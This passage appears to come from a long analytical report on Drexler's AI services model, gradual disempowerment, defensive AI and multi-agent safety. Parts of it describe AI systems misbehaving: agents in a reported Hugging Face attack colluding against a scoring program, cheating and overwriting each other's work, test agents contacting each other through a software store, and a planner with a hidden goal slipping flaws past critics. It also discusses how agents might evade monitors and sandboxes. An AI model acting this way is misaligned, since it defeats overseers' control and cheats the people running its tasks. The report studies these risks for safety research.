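Every service in this account could be doing its job properly. Attempts to fix the problem can also move it elsewhere. If a state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it makes up for lost wages, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

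In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. He points out that the feedback in them always makes things worse, although people have resisted new technologies in the past and changed their course. He also argues that people react to what they expect. A solvent bank can fail if its customers believe it will, and fear of losing work to AI could set off serious conflict long before AI can do that work.

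This is a fair criticism of a forecast in which society declines quietly, but it is less convincing as a reason for confidence. Strikes, votes and refusals to obey get much of their force from employers' and governments' dependence on people, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to shrink. Opposition is likely to work better while employers and governments still need the protesters, so its timing matters as much as its strength.

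### Services that please the people they harm

Drexler expected market pressure to favor seductive advisers, and the same pressure applies to any service that competes for buyers, even if no supplier wants to hurt anyone. He compares the result with foods made to stimulate appetite at the expense of health. He expects that as the technology advances, the leading concern will be people using AI to deceive others for profit and power.

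The evidence on persuasion has grown stronger since he wrote. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. The experiment measures persuasive ability rather than harm, since the donations went to charity. But someone could use the same ability to sell bad loans, and an AI system could reach more people in an evening than a canvasser can.

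Kulveit and colleagues also argue that harmful ideas have always needed people to spread them, which has limited the damage because a community ruined by an idea stops passing it on. If AI systems produce and circulate much of what people read, an idea could keep spreading after it had ruined the people who believed it. People would also have less time to learn to recognize new kinds of manipulation.

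One small precedent is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with Sydney so widely that it entered later models' training data, and even models from other companies could take on the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because language models could easily reproduce it.

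Drexler thinks effective countermeasures will probably need AI that can influence large audiences. Whoever ran such a system would hold the kind of power over opinion that it was meant to resist. Kulveit and colleagues find the same difficulty in state control of culture, which protects people from manipulative companies by making them more dependent on the state.

### Many suppliers or few

How serious each of these risks becomes depends partly on who develops AI. In section 33, Drexler expects AI capabilities to spread because developers can copy and retrain any design, so he thinks no single system will outweigh the rest of the world's AI. In section 34, he allows that one group could pull far ahead if its private tools steeply accelerate its own research. The services model would work much the same inside one dominant organization as across many.

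There is evidence of both wide access to AI and concentrated control over it. Anyone can download a capable general model, while Jedlička describes leading AI research as controlled by seven large American technology companies and a handful of other firms, with support from banks and government. Neither arrangement is safer against every risk.

| Risk | Many suppliers | A few suppliers |
|---|---|---|
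| Misuse | An attacker can change supplier or split a job among several | Each supplier sees more of a user's requests and can cut the user off |
| Seizure of power | Rivals and citizens have comparable systems | A few insiders may have abilities that nobody can match |
| Gradual loss of influence | Firms and states are under pressure to replace people quickly | Fewer parties must agree to slow down, but each has more political weight |
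| Harmful appeal | Suppliers compete for attention | A few companies' choices shape what most people see |

Drexler suggests a middle course in which different organizations hold complementary abilities, so that each depends on the others and can see some of what they do. For example, a government could rely on one company for its models and another to monitor them. The arrangement would fail if the companies merged or if a leader could order both to cooperate.

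### Whether familiar tools still work

The best argument for obedient services is that they leave a person responsible, so people can deal with misuse without working out an AI system's goals. Courts can punish a thief who used an AI service, and the prospect of prison deters most people. Suppliers such as Anthropic can close hackers' accounts, and customers can leave a dishonest adviser for a better one. Defenders can also buy the same services as attackers.

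Law, competition and access rules are weakest where the risks are greatest. Law restrains a ruler only if judges and police are willing to enforce it, and a ruler with automated police depends on fewer people's cooperation. Competition checks a supplier that abuses its position, but it also rewards the most seductive product. Access rules keep dangerous abilities from criminals but leave the supplier in control of those abilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and as the work of many parties, which leaves a court with no obvious defendant. The paper places most of the remedy downstream, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can meet their basic needs.

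For ordinary misuse, the services model probably lowers the total risk, because societies have long experience with criminals and almost none with independent machines. For seizures of power, it mostly shifts the source of the risk from the machine to its owner, and may increase the risk, because an owner trying to seize power needs machines that reliably obey. The net effect depends as much on who owns the services as on how well they work.

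Drexler's idea of a system-level tropism describes the gradual loss of human influence better than his division between what AI might choose and what people might choose, because the loss can happen without anyone choosing it. Detecting such a tendency would require measuring institutions as well as testing services. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of economic output separately from the shares of labor and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision.

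## Using advanced services for defense, and abundance as a reason to cooperate

Services that would help a thief or a dictator could also help everyone else prepare defenses against them. In his 2019 report, Drexler argues that people could use superintelligent-level services to build defenses strong enough to hold off hostile AI agents. In later talks and essays, he argues that AI could create so much wealth that rivals would have little reason to fight over it. The two ideas depend on each other, because a country that expects to become rich still has to worry about attack.

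### Supercapabilities and superpowers

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists six abilities that could help an AI system take control of the world: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and producing wealth. He calls such an ability a superpower only when one agent is far better at the task than the rest of civilization combined, so two rivals can't both have the same superpower.

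In section 31, Drexler uses "supercapabilities" for abilities that are enormous by today's standards, regardless of who else has them. A superpower also depends on who else has the technology and what they have done with it, and people can influence both. Suppose a program can find a way into any computer in the world. If only one person has it, that person has a superpower. If software makers have already run the same program on their own products and repaired the flaws it found, a thief who gets a copy has a supercapability but can't use it to break into those products.

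The distinction shows that superintelligence doesn't automatically bring dominance. But abilities may not stay evenly spread, and Drexler allows that one group could pull far ahead.

### Four steps to an AI-stable world

If powerful services come before any AGI agent, as Drexler predicts, people could use them for advice and security. Section 29 of the report says that people "will (or readily could)" have such services in time. The words in brackets make the claim easier to defend but less reassuring, since people may not do what they could.

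Section 32 describes where this might lead, which Drexler calls an "AI-stable" world. In such a world, physical security would hold whatever hostile or unaligned actors wanted. He proposes four steps:

1. *Design contests.* One group of AI systems invents attacks and another invents defenses. Simulations can favor the attackers by assuming that their methods work well, while giving the defenders far more equipment. The contests should cover nearly everything that physics allows anyone to build, so that no later invention comes as a surprise.
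2. *Early deployment.* People install the winning defenses before the threat exists, with more resources than they seem to need.
3. *Surveillance.* Monitors gather enough information to put an upper limit on the physical damage each untrusted actor could do. They don't need to know what the actor intends.
4. *Physical security.* Security systems block any threat the monitors find. Crude systems might have to restrict severely what people can own or do, while well-designed ones could interfere less.

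Drexler prefers using advanced services for defense to hoping that one AGI agent with good values will run the world. He argues that nobody can define human values in a way that everyone would accept, and that powerful countries would attack such an agent before it took control. His alternative requires agreement only about physical safety. He also thinks strong security would let people live under ordinary law alongside digital minds that deserve moral consideration, without stunting or enslaving those minds.

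Drexler calls this an abstract sketch and sets aside the "thorny" questions of what people want and how they see one another, which account for much of the difficulty.

### Whether anyone would oppose the preparation

The plan needs a period of what Drexler calls "unopposed preparation", and Wei Dai doubted that such a period would ever come. So far, attack and defense have advanced together, partly because people use the same general models for both.

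The order can even reverse, as it did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, when safeguards against misuse kept a powerful tool from the victim while the attackers had it. OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safeguards, while the people responding at Hugging Face couldn't use the leading models at all, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model* quotes him as welcoming OpenAI's later changes because they closed this gap.

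Rival countries may also oppose each other's preparations. Drexler describes the security dilemma, in which one country's defenses look threatening to another. A country with a perfect missile shield, for instance, could launch its own missiles without fear of retaliation, so its rivals have a reason to stop it from finishing the shield. Drexler proposes defenses that can't be used to attack, but people would have to agree on which systems qualify before either side felt safe enough to wait.

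### Early access for defenders in 2026

Cybersecurity is the closest real test of the idea that good actors should get powerful services first. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it to the public. IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race* reports that the project started with 12 named partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and later added about 40 critical infrastructure operators.

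OpenAI announced its own program, Daybreak, on 11 May. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches Daybreak for AI-Powered Vulnerability Detection and Patch Validation* (2026), Daybreak maps the ways an attacker might realistically get into a piece of software, tests suspected flaws in an isolated environment and proposes repairs. Ordinary users get a model with standard safeguards, verified defenders get one with fewer restrictions, and a few organizations get a permissive version for authorized break-in tests.

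In August OpenAI divided the program into Daybreak Blue, for a broad range of defensive work, and Daybreak Red, for finding flaws and simulating attacks. Security companies use the models on behalf of their customers, who don't get direct access. Mboizi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* that the company then promised $1 billion in subsidized access, training and support over six months.

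The programs have shown that AI can find many real flaws before criminals exploit them. Mozilla released a version of its Firefox browser with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it found while evaluating Mythos Preview. More than 30 open-source projects, including Python and cURL, have joined an effort called Patch the Planet, according to ITPro's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cyber program*.

Repairing flaws is harder than finding them. In March, HackerOne, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, paused its program for widely used internet software because AI was helping researchers find flaws faster than volunteers could fix them. Volunteers also had to read plausible reports of flaws that didn't exist. Suppose a project receives 15 genuine reports a week and can fix 20. If AI raises those numbers to 60 and 40, the project fixes flaws twice as fast but has a backlog of about 520 after six months.

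Publishing a software fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Security researcher Himanshu Anand said AI can turn this comparison into a working attack in 30 minutes. A company that takes a week to install the update is then exposed for nearly the whole week. Better flaw-finding won't help the company much unless it installs updates faster, which depends on its staff, its budget and the age of its machines.

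The head start also doesn't last long. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, a gap within the margin of error. Mythos Preview also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in two. These similar results support Drexler's view that competing developers can keep any one of them from having a superpower. But they also suggest that defenders may have only weeks or months before others have a similar tool. By early September, OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical", which means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems on its own (Kovacs, 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra Crosses ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold After Finding Zero-Days*).

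Restricting access also means someone must choose which defenders get it. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying that it isn't practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", yet OpenAI verifies applicants and decides which of them get the more powerful models. OpenAI admits in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that too many defenders lack access. The announcement lists partners and safeguards but doesn't report whether customers now repair dangerous flaws sooner or suffer fewer break-ins, which would be better measures of defense.

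### Whether defense can beat attack

Defenders of software have a long-term advantage because they can write programs with fewer flaws to begin with. Drexler points to seL4, an operating system core whose designers have mathematically proved that it meets its specification. If AI makes such proofs easier to produce, software makers could spend less time finding and patching flaws. But a proof covers only the properties in the specification, and it doesn't stop an employee from being tricked into giving away a password.

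Biological attacks are harder to defend against, since nobody can quickly repair billions of human bodies. Drexler proposes intervening earlier. In his 2025 essay *Coercive Cooperation*, he writes, "Advanced AI resources, properly positioned, can thwart anything." He suggests that even if an engineered pandemic were impossible to stop, AI systems could monitor gene synthesis everywhere and prevent anyone from making the organism.

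That claim depends mostly on defenders being "properly positioned". They have the advantage if a dangerous project has to pass through a few places they can watch, but not if a single laboratory they miss is enough to carry it out. The case for defense in biology therefore relies on surveillance of nearly everyone.

### Who runs the surveillance

Drexler recognizes that this sounds dystopian. In *Security without dystopia* (2024) he proposes "structured transparency", which means designing a monitoring system to reveal particular facts and hide the rest. Its tools include automatic redaction, limits on the number and kinds of questions an inspector can ask, and locks that need permission from several parties to open.

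Software at each gene synthesis supplier could compare every order with a list of dangerous sequences and report only the matches. Inspectors could open the file of a customer whose order matched only if two separate authorities agreed.

Such a system would still investigate many innocent people. Suppose suppliers handle 10 million orders a year, 50 of them dangerous, and the software catches nearly all of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. The software would raise about 10,000 false alarms, or roughly 200 for every dangerous order. How much privacy remains would depend on what inspectors could see after an alarm.

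These tools restrain an operator who has to follow the rules but do little about one who can rewrite them. A system that can find and stop any threat would also be very useful to someone planning a coup. Dividing control among rival countries would help, because each could object if another changed the rules, but each could also block an urgent investigation. Drexler calls for "impartial" security services and acknowledges that this raises questions about constitutional order that his report doesn't answer.

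### Why a larger total could make fighting pointless

Rivals must be willing to cooperate to build even a good defensive system. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a 2018 talk in London, Drexler argued that AI could give them a reason to do so. He uses "paretotopia" for futures so abundant that nearly every party gains greatly from reaching them together. The name comes from economics, where a change is Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

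Drexler compares modest growth with very large growth. Suppose two countries each hold 1 unit of resources. If the total grows by 50%, to 3, and one country takes 90% of it, the other is left with 0.3 and is worse off than before. If the total grows a thousandfold, to 2,000, the same split leaves the other country with 200. He pictures a world where billionaires build starships and the global poor have only orbital spacecraft.

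He assumes that the value of resources grows with their logarithm, so each doubling adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is then worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. To illustrate how this affects the case for war, two countries could split 100 units of resources equally or fight over them, leaving the winner with 99 and the loser with 1. An equal split is worth ln 50, or about 3.91, to each country. Winning is worth ln 99, or about 4.60, and losing is worth ln 1, which is 0. Fighting has a higher expected value than splitting only if the chance of winning, multiplied by 4.60, exceeds 3.91, which requires a chance above 85%.

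| Total to share | If value rises in step with resources | If value follows the logarithm | If wants fill up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 58% | 67% |
| 100 | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 92% | 99.99% |

Each figure is the chance of winning above which fighting is the better choice. The last column sets the value of *x* units at 1 − 1/*x*, which stays below 1 however large *x* is. The argument depends on how quickly extra resources lose their value. A ruler who values a second galaxy as much as the first has no more reason for peace when there are 10,000 units than when there are 3.

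The logarithm also gives a weaker result than Drexler's wording sometimes suggests. Taking 90% instead of 50% is worth the same amount, ln 1.8 or about 0.59, whether the total is 3 or 10,000. Only the value of the peaceful share, which a fight puts at risk, grows with the total. In the 2024 essay that repeats the talk's title, Drexler concedes that the formula treats such gains alike at small and large totals, but replies that most people would try much harder to double their current income than to double a windfall of $100 million.

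Even with a million units, the probability of winning needed to justify an attack rises only to 95% in the logarithmic column, so a government that felt sure of victory would still attack. Drexler therefore adds an argument about uncertainty. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later summary of his newsletter, he writes that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because secret programs, new algorithms and the course of a war between AI systems are all hard to predict. The two arguments are much stronger together, since abundance raises the odds a country would need before attacking and uncertainty makes it hard to believe the country has them. However, many leaders have been confident for bad reasons.

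### Status and security

Economic growth can't create more of some things people want, such as a disputed island or the position of most powerful country. Drexler thinks great wealth can soften rivalry over status by letting everyone live well while keeping their rank. This suits those already at the top, but not those who want to replace them. He also says that the desire for power over others "remains problematic".

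We can quantify the objection using the payoffs in *Coercive Cooperation*. Drexler scores mutual cooperation at 95 for each side, victory at 100 and defeat at −100, so a country should try to dominate only if its chance of winning exceeds 97.5%. But he notes that the small gap between 95 and 100 may undervalue "the joys of crushing an adversary" or regaining sacred territory. If a government valued victory at 150, the threshold would fall to 78%.

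Security also depends on how a country's resources compare with those of others. Drexler argues that another country's wealth isn't a threat unless that country uses it against you, but a country with nine times the resources can build more weapons if it later turns hostile. He accepts in his summary that abundance "doesn't address security". Without a working defense, countries would have to compete for shares of the new wealth to be safe, even if they had no other use for it.

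### Promises without an enforcer

Two governments could agree to share everything equally and still not trust each other. Suppose they plan to split 10,000 units, but one gains a 95% chance of winning a war partway through. That exceeds the 92% threshold, so by its own calculation it should break the agreement. The other government can foresee this and may refuse to sign. An agreement has to keep either side from getting too far ahead at any stage, which is harder than agreeing on how to divide the result.

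*Defense-favoured coordination*, a set of design sketches, suggests that AI could help with the bargaining by handling complicated negotiations among many parties and acting as a trusted intermediary. Each side could share sensitive information with the AI without revealing it to the other. An inspection system could then confirm, for example, that a country's computing power stayed below an agreed limit without revealing what the country was computing. Both sides would have to trust the intermediary, and they would still need a way to punish any violations.

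Drexler also proposes that a country which understands the benefits of shared security should press a reluctant rival to accept it. He relies on Thomas Schelling's distinction between a threat, which promises a punishment, and a warning, which describes what will happen anyway. "An arms race could destroy us both" is a warning, and it needs no special credibility. But Drexler expects the pressure to come partly from the arms race itself, and he writes in the same essay that, under deep uncertainty, pursuing deterrence looks the same as pursuing superiority. A rival could therefore mistake pressure to cooperate for preparation to dominate.

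### A race that comes before the abundance

The calculation assumes that governments make a single decision about all future growth. Real governments would see growth arrive in stages, and Drexler acknowledges that a series of small decisions would not produce the same result. Suppose each country starts with 1 unit and the total doubles ten times. If they treat all ten doublings as one choice, fighting is worth it only for a country whose chance of winning is above about 91%. If they decide again at each doubling, and a loser keeps what it had before that round, fighting over the new gains is worth it above 63%. The prospect of abundance therefore restrains leaders only if they believe in it before it arrives.

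During the race, rivals may see mainly the danger. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Ferguson (2026) describes one race among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers, neither of them meaningfully regulated. Some of the new wealth may also go to whoever arrives first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists races to grab resources in space among the challenges that rapid progress could bring, and argues that people can't always leave such problems for future AI systems to solve.

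Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt his view in advance. In the 2018 talk, he predicted that events would eventually give ordinary policy a "hard shove". Until then, he wanted analysts to work out agreements that would seem reasonable to the US military, the Chinese Communist Party, billionaires and the rural poor, so that leaders would have a plan ready when their old assumptions failed.

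### What rivals did in 2026

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to begin regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts, which say the talks will cover "risks and benefits". The US government called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the name isn't evidence that either government is planning for superintelligence in Drexler's sense.

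By November the agenda was a little more specific. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said they would also keep competing. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

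An incident channel can prevent one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. Both countries would want that even if AI never made anyone richer, so the agreement is better evidence that they fear the same thing than that they hope for abundance. The agreement also does not limit what either country builds.

Company leaders publicly called for going further. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the speed of development, and international cooperation. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators and that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could supply some of the verification that Drexler's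 argument requires, and a company can admit them without waiting for its rivals. But a company that slows development alone may lose customers and researchers to one that doesn't. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, noting that Meta had already delayed a model over safety concerns.

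## What the services model asks of alignment research

Most alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, examines one model at a time. If Drexler is even partly right, researchers should also examine how developers connect models, what each model can access, and who checks the models' work. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, who will also have to decide what to examine.

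### The agenda in Drexler's report

Drexler never wanted researchers to stop studying dangerous agents. People will want systems that plan and act, so in section II.5.7 of his report Drexler lists what research on such agents can still contribute:

- ways to define bounded tasks for agents that maximize utility
- better alignment with human values, so that agents can safely take on less bounded tasks
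- knowledge of which combinations of design and task become dangerous
- an account of how evolutionary pressure could make systems behave strategically when nobody thinks of them as agents
- ways to use powerful services against the risks that agents bring

Defining a bounded task is harder than it sounds, since developers must choose its penalties before they know how difficult the job will be.

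Section 15.6 adds thirteen topics about systems built from many parts. They include the conditions under which such systems misbehave in ways nobody planned, and the incentives developers would have to violate safety guidelines. Drexler lists these without methods, but a researcher could take a combination like the museum's ticket campaign and add, one at a time, sales feedback, lasting memory and permission to start workers, recording which addition leads to false advertising. Every version would contain the same models, so testing the models alone would not reveal the difference.

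Drexler also wanted interim safety guidelines. Developers could start by writing down the good engineering practices they already followed, such as retraining varied designs and studying their surprising behavior. This would take little effort and would involve them in a process that could later address larger dangers. He could recommend such a modest start because he thought the technology of the time posed no catastrophic risks. That is much harder to say of current technology, now that OpenAI has rated one of its own models "Critical" for hacking. Existing practice can also be unsafe, as when OpenAI's supposedly isolated test agents found one another through a software store they all used.

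### From a forecast to a research field

In the first attempt to build a research program on the report, Vojta Kovařík (2020) and his collaborators wanted to study one technical problem from Drexler's model. They found that they couldn't yet define the basic concepts, model the problems, or even say what the problems were. Kovařík therefore wrote an introductory document, which he summarized in *AI Services as a Research Paradigm*.

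He broadened Drexler's picture to include collections of services that can't do everything, because AI could transform the world before it could do everything. He also counted people as service providers, since even advanced AI would depend on human organizations. He then suggested turning Drexler's informal claims into precise hypotheses. To make the claim that AGI agents offer no compelling value precise, researchers would need a formal definition of agency and a comparison of how efficiently narrow and general algorithms do the same work.

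Rohin Shah objected that Kovařík's definition of a task did not distinguish services from agents, because "become supreme ruler of the world" would also count as a task. Kovařík replied that one system might build a house by asking the client routine questions, choosing a standard design and ordering the work from other services, while another might pursue the same result in a much more agent-like way. His example suggests that a definition of a service has to limit how a system works as well as what it produces.

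Shah also thought most of the research questions were about how to design a good society in a time of rapid technological change. They ranged from unemployment and blackmail to preventing correlated errors, and he would have looked for economists and political theorists, instead of AI researchers, to work on many of them. Another commenter, Michael Dennis, replied that laws and contracts work because of how people respond to them. He argued that someone would have to build AI systems that respond in a similar way, and that only AI researchers could do that.

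Each view is partly right. Unemployment still looks like a question for economists, but computer scientists now measure correlated errors between models and how mistakes spread through teams of agents, two problems that Kovařík had identified as partly technical.

Some of this work continued under other names. Kovařík's collaborators included Chris van Merwijk, a co-author of the paper on learned optimization, and Jan Kulveit, who later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. *Announcing the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group* describes a project, inspired by Drexler, on "ecosystems of AI services" in worlds where systems differ in power, specialization and agency. The project defines these worlds as ones where no single agent is strong enough to take over, an assumption that Drexler's critics doubt.

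### Open agencies

In 2023, Drexler proposed a design for large projects such as building a factory or developing a drug. He called it an "open agency", using "agency" in the sense of an organization. Suppose a health ministry wants a vaccine factory:

1. Officials write down the goal, the budget and the constraints, and give them to several generative models as a prompt.
2. The models write many different plans, most of which the ministry will throw away.
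3. Other models criticize and compare the plans.
4. Officials choose a plan with the critics' help.
5. Task-focused agents each carry out a small part, such as ordering the refrigeration units, with a schedule and a budget.
6. Separate monitoring systems evaluate the results, and officials revise the plan before the next stage.

Drexler contrasts this with giving the whole project to one agent:

| Safety problem | One agent | Open agency |
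|---|---|---|
| Can people change its goals? | It may defend them | The goal is a prompt that people can rewrite |
| Can people understand its plans? | Plans may stay hidden inside it | Plans must be explicit, because other systems carry them out |
| Will it seek power? | An open-ended goal can motivate secret plans | Each task has a limit on time and money |
| Must people get the goals right at the start? | They may have only one chance | They keep directing and adjusting many systems |

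Drexler accepts that a single agent may be efficient and harmless for narrow jobs such as driving a car. He also warns against reading the design as a set of separate models, since it describes roles that one large model could fill. This answers the complaint that general-purpose models have made the services model obsolete, but using one model for every role makes it much harder to keep the critics independent.

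A calculation shows why that matters. Suppose the models write 60 plans, 3 of which contain a dangerous flaw, and two independent critics each catch 80% of flawed plans and never reject a sound one. On average, 0.12 flawed plans survive alongside 57 sound ones, so a ministry that picked at random would get a flawed plan about 0.2% of the time. Now suppose the planning model has a hidden goal that puts the flaw in all 60 plans. The critics let through 2.4 plans on average, all of them dangerous, but the ministry would see that the critics had rejected nearly everything, which is a clear warning. If the critics were copies of the planner and overlooked the same flaw, all 60 plans would pass and the ministry would get no warning.

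The selection process can also create problems. One reader objected that even if each part were mostly aligned, the arrangement would pressure them to win larger budgets. Training the planners on which proposals officials accept would also bring back the problem of advisers learning to persuade.

*Role Architectures* gives the main reason to think the approach could still work with imperfect models. A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types into it, which may be impossible to guarantee. A model that receives only supplier quotations and can only fill in an order form has to behave well in far fewer situations. This lowers the standard that alignment has to meet, though less so for a planner for the whole factory, which would need much wider inputs.

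### A stricter version that relies on proof

David Dalrymple (davidad) also used the phrase "open agency" for a more demanding design in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, AI systems close to human-level generality would help build a detailed simulation of the world. Developers would then use the simulation to train an AI and formally verify that it respected people's coarse preferences and avoided catastrophes.

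For an electricity grid, a coarse preference might be that no hospital loses power for more than a minute. Engineers would train a control system on a simulated grid and then look for a mathematical proof that the system always meets this requirement. Such a proof wouldn't depend on the honesty of critics, but it would cover only what was in the simulation. If the simulation left out a way that ice can bring down two power lines at once, the proof wouldn't cover that failure.

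Dalrymple noted in March 2024 that Safeguarded AI, his program for the British government research funder ARIA, had largely replaced this early draft. He still regards the program as an open agency architecture.

Both designs face the objection that dividing up the work only moves the alignment problem, because either the parts lack what makes a general intelligence powerful, or one of them has so much of it that people must align that part. In Dalrymple's design, that part would most likely be the system that developers train inside the simulation. Drexler has answered that he doesn't assume the parts are weak, only that collusion among very capable systems would be difficult under conditions that developers can easily arrange. His answer therefore depends on keeping those conditions in place.

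### When no single agent is general

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat Drexler's model as a precedent for what they call "patchwork AGI". They suggest that the ability to do any task people routinely do may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. This could happen suddenly, for instance when someone introduces a better orchestrator, and people might not notice at first. They would also call a network a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if its agents set the objectives and hired human experts only for narrow jobs.

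Existing tests would detect it poorly because most of them examine one system. Tomašev and colleagues propose tracking which tasks the best teams can do that no member can do alone, and looking for stable groups of agents that exchange unusually large amounts of information. The dangers they mention include collusion and coordination failures, which they take from a 2025 report on multi-agent risks by Lewis Hammond and colleagues for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did both when they joined forces against the scoring program and overwrote one another's work.

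Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defense:

- *Market rules.* Agents trade with one another in a sandbox, an environment with controlled connections to the outside world. They pay for harm to others, so an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates is charged a higher fee. Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop trading when activity rises suspiciously fast.
- *Standards for each agent.* Every agent must be aligned, resist manipulation and stop when an authorized person tells it to.
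- *Monitoring.* Overseers watch the whole network and keep some alarm thresholds secret, because agents might otherwise stay just below them.
- *Law and institutions.* Courts can hold a group of agents liable as they do a company, insurers can charge more for risky agents, and regulators can limit how much computing power one group controls.

The sandbox idea comes from *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), which distinguishes designed economies from spontaneous ones, and closed economies from open ones. In a spontaneous, open economy, agents simply take part in the human economy, which is where the world is heading by default. Somebody would therefore have to build the sandbox's boundary and persuade companies to stay inside it. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, since every connection that makes the sandbox useful is also a possible way out.

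The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of these defenses. A circuit breaker might have stopped it early, because messages multiplied within hours of the first request for help. But the agents were communicating through a software store that wasn't designed for that, so a monitor that watched only the official channels would have missed them. Financial penalties would probably have done less. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put down a deposit before risky jobs and lose it if they misbehave. If cheating gains $300 and overseers catch it 10% of the time, the deposit must exceed $3,000 to make cheating unprofitable. The risk of losing a deposit should matter to a company that owns agents, but it would probably have mattered less to the agents in the attack, which gave up their own chances of success to help the group.

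Tomašev and colleagues describe many of the measures in their design as not yet fully developed. In March 2026, *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* still listed the gap between checking each agent and assuring the safety of the whole system as an open problem.

### Where the effort should go

Tomašev and colleagues want more alignment research to focus on designing agent markets and safe protocols for interaction. Their best reason is that people can inspect and regulate what passes between agents more easily than what happens inside a neural network. Drexler likewise expects separate roles and small steps to make imperfect alignment methods more effective and failures less catastrophic.

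Developers now build nearly every service from a general model, which is the best reason to concentrate on that model. A flaw in it can affect the planner, the critic and the monitor at once. Tomašev and colleagues themselves require every agent to be aligned, and they note that their safeguards work well only if the layers fail for largely unrelated reasons. Yet they count it as an advantage that agents can be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to be misaligned with one another, though this similarity also makes them more likely to fail together.

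Whether to improve individual safeguards or reduce the flaws they share depends on how likely a shared failure is. Suppose a system has four safeguards that each fail independently 10% of the time, and that one flaw defeats all of them together with probability *c*. The chance that everything fails is *c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1⁴. If *c* is 2%, the total is about 2.01%. Halving one safeguard's failure rate barely changes this, while halving *c* cuts it to about 1.01%. If *c* is one in a million, the total is about 0.01%, and halving one safeguard's failure rate nearly halves it. Nobody knows the real value of *c*. Safeguards that don't depend on a language model, such as spending limits, separate networks and human inspectors, should keep it lower.

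The most persuasive reason to move effort toward systems and institutions would be evidence that agents that had each passed demanding individual tests behaved dangerously as a group, especially if changing how they were connected stopped it. Good evidence that critics with different training catch one another's deceptions would also support the move. Effort should move toward the general model if researchers found a harmful goal that arose without anyone planting it and survived adaptation to many roles, or if critics built from the same model regularly approved its bad plans. The experiments on hidden goals come close to showing such a goal, but in most of them researchers chose the harmful training data themselves.

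The Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the question. Sharing messages let the agents attempt something larger than any one agent's task, but individual agents had started looking for ways to cheat before they found one another.

An experiment could separate the two causes by giving groups of agents the same impossible tasks. Half the groups would use an ordinary model and half a version with better alignment training. Within each half, the agents in some groups would share a message store, while those in other groups would have separate stores and a direct line to a human supervisor. If the second arrangement prevented most of the misconduct with either model, system design would deserve more of the funding. If the model with better alignment training behaved well under both arrangements and the ordinary model under neither, the general model would still be the bottleneck. Outside researchers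 can vary the arrangement, but they can retrain a model only if its weights are public.
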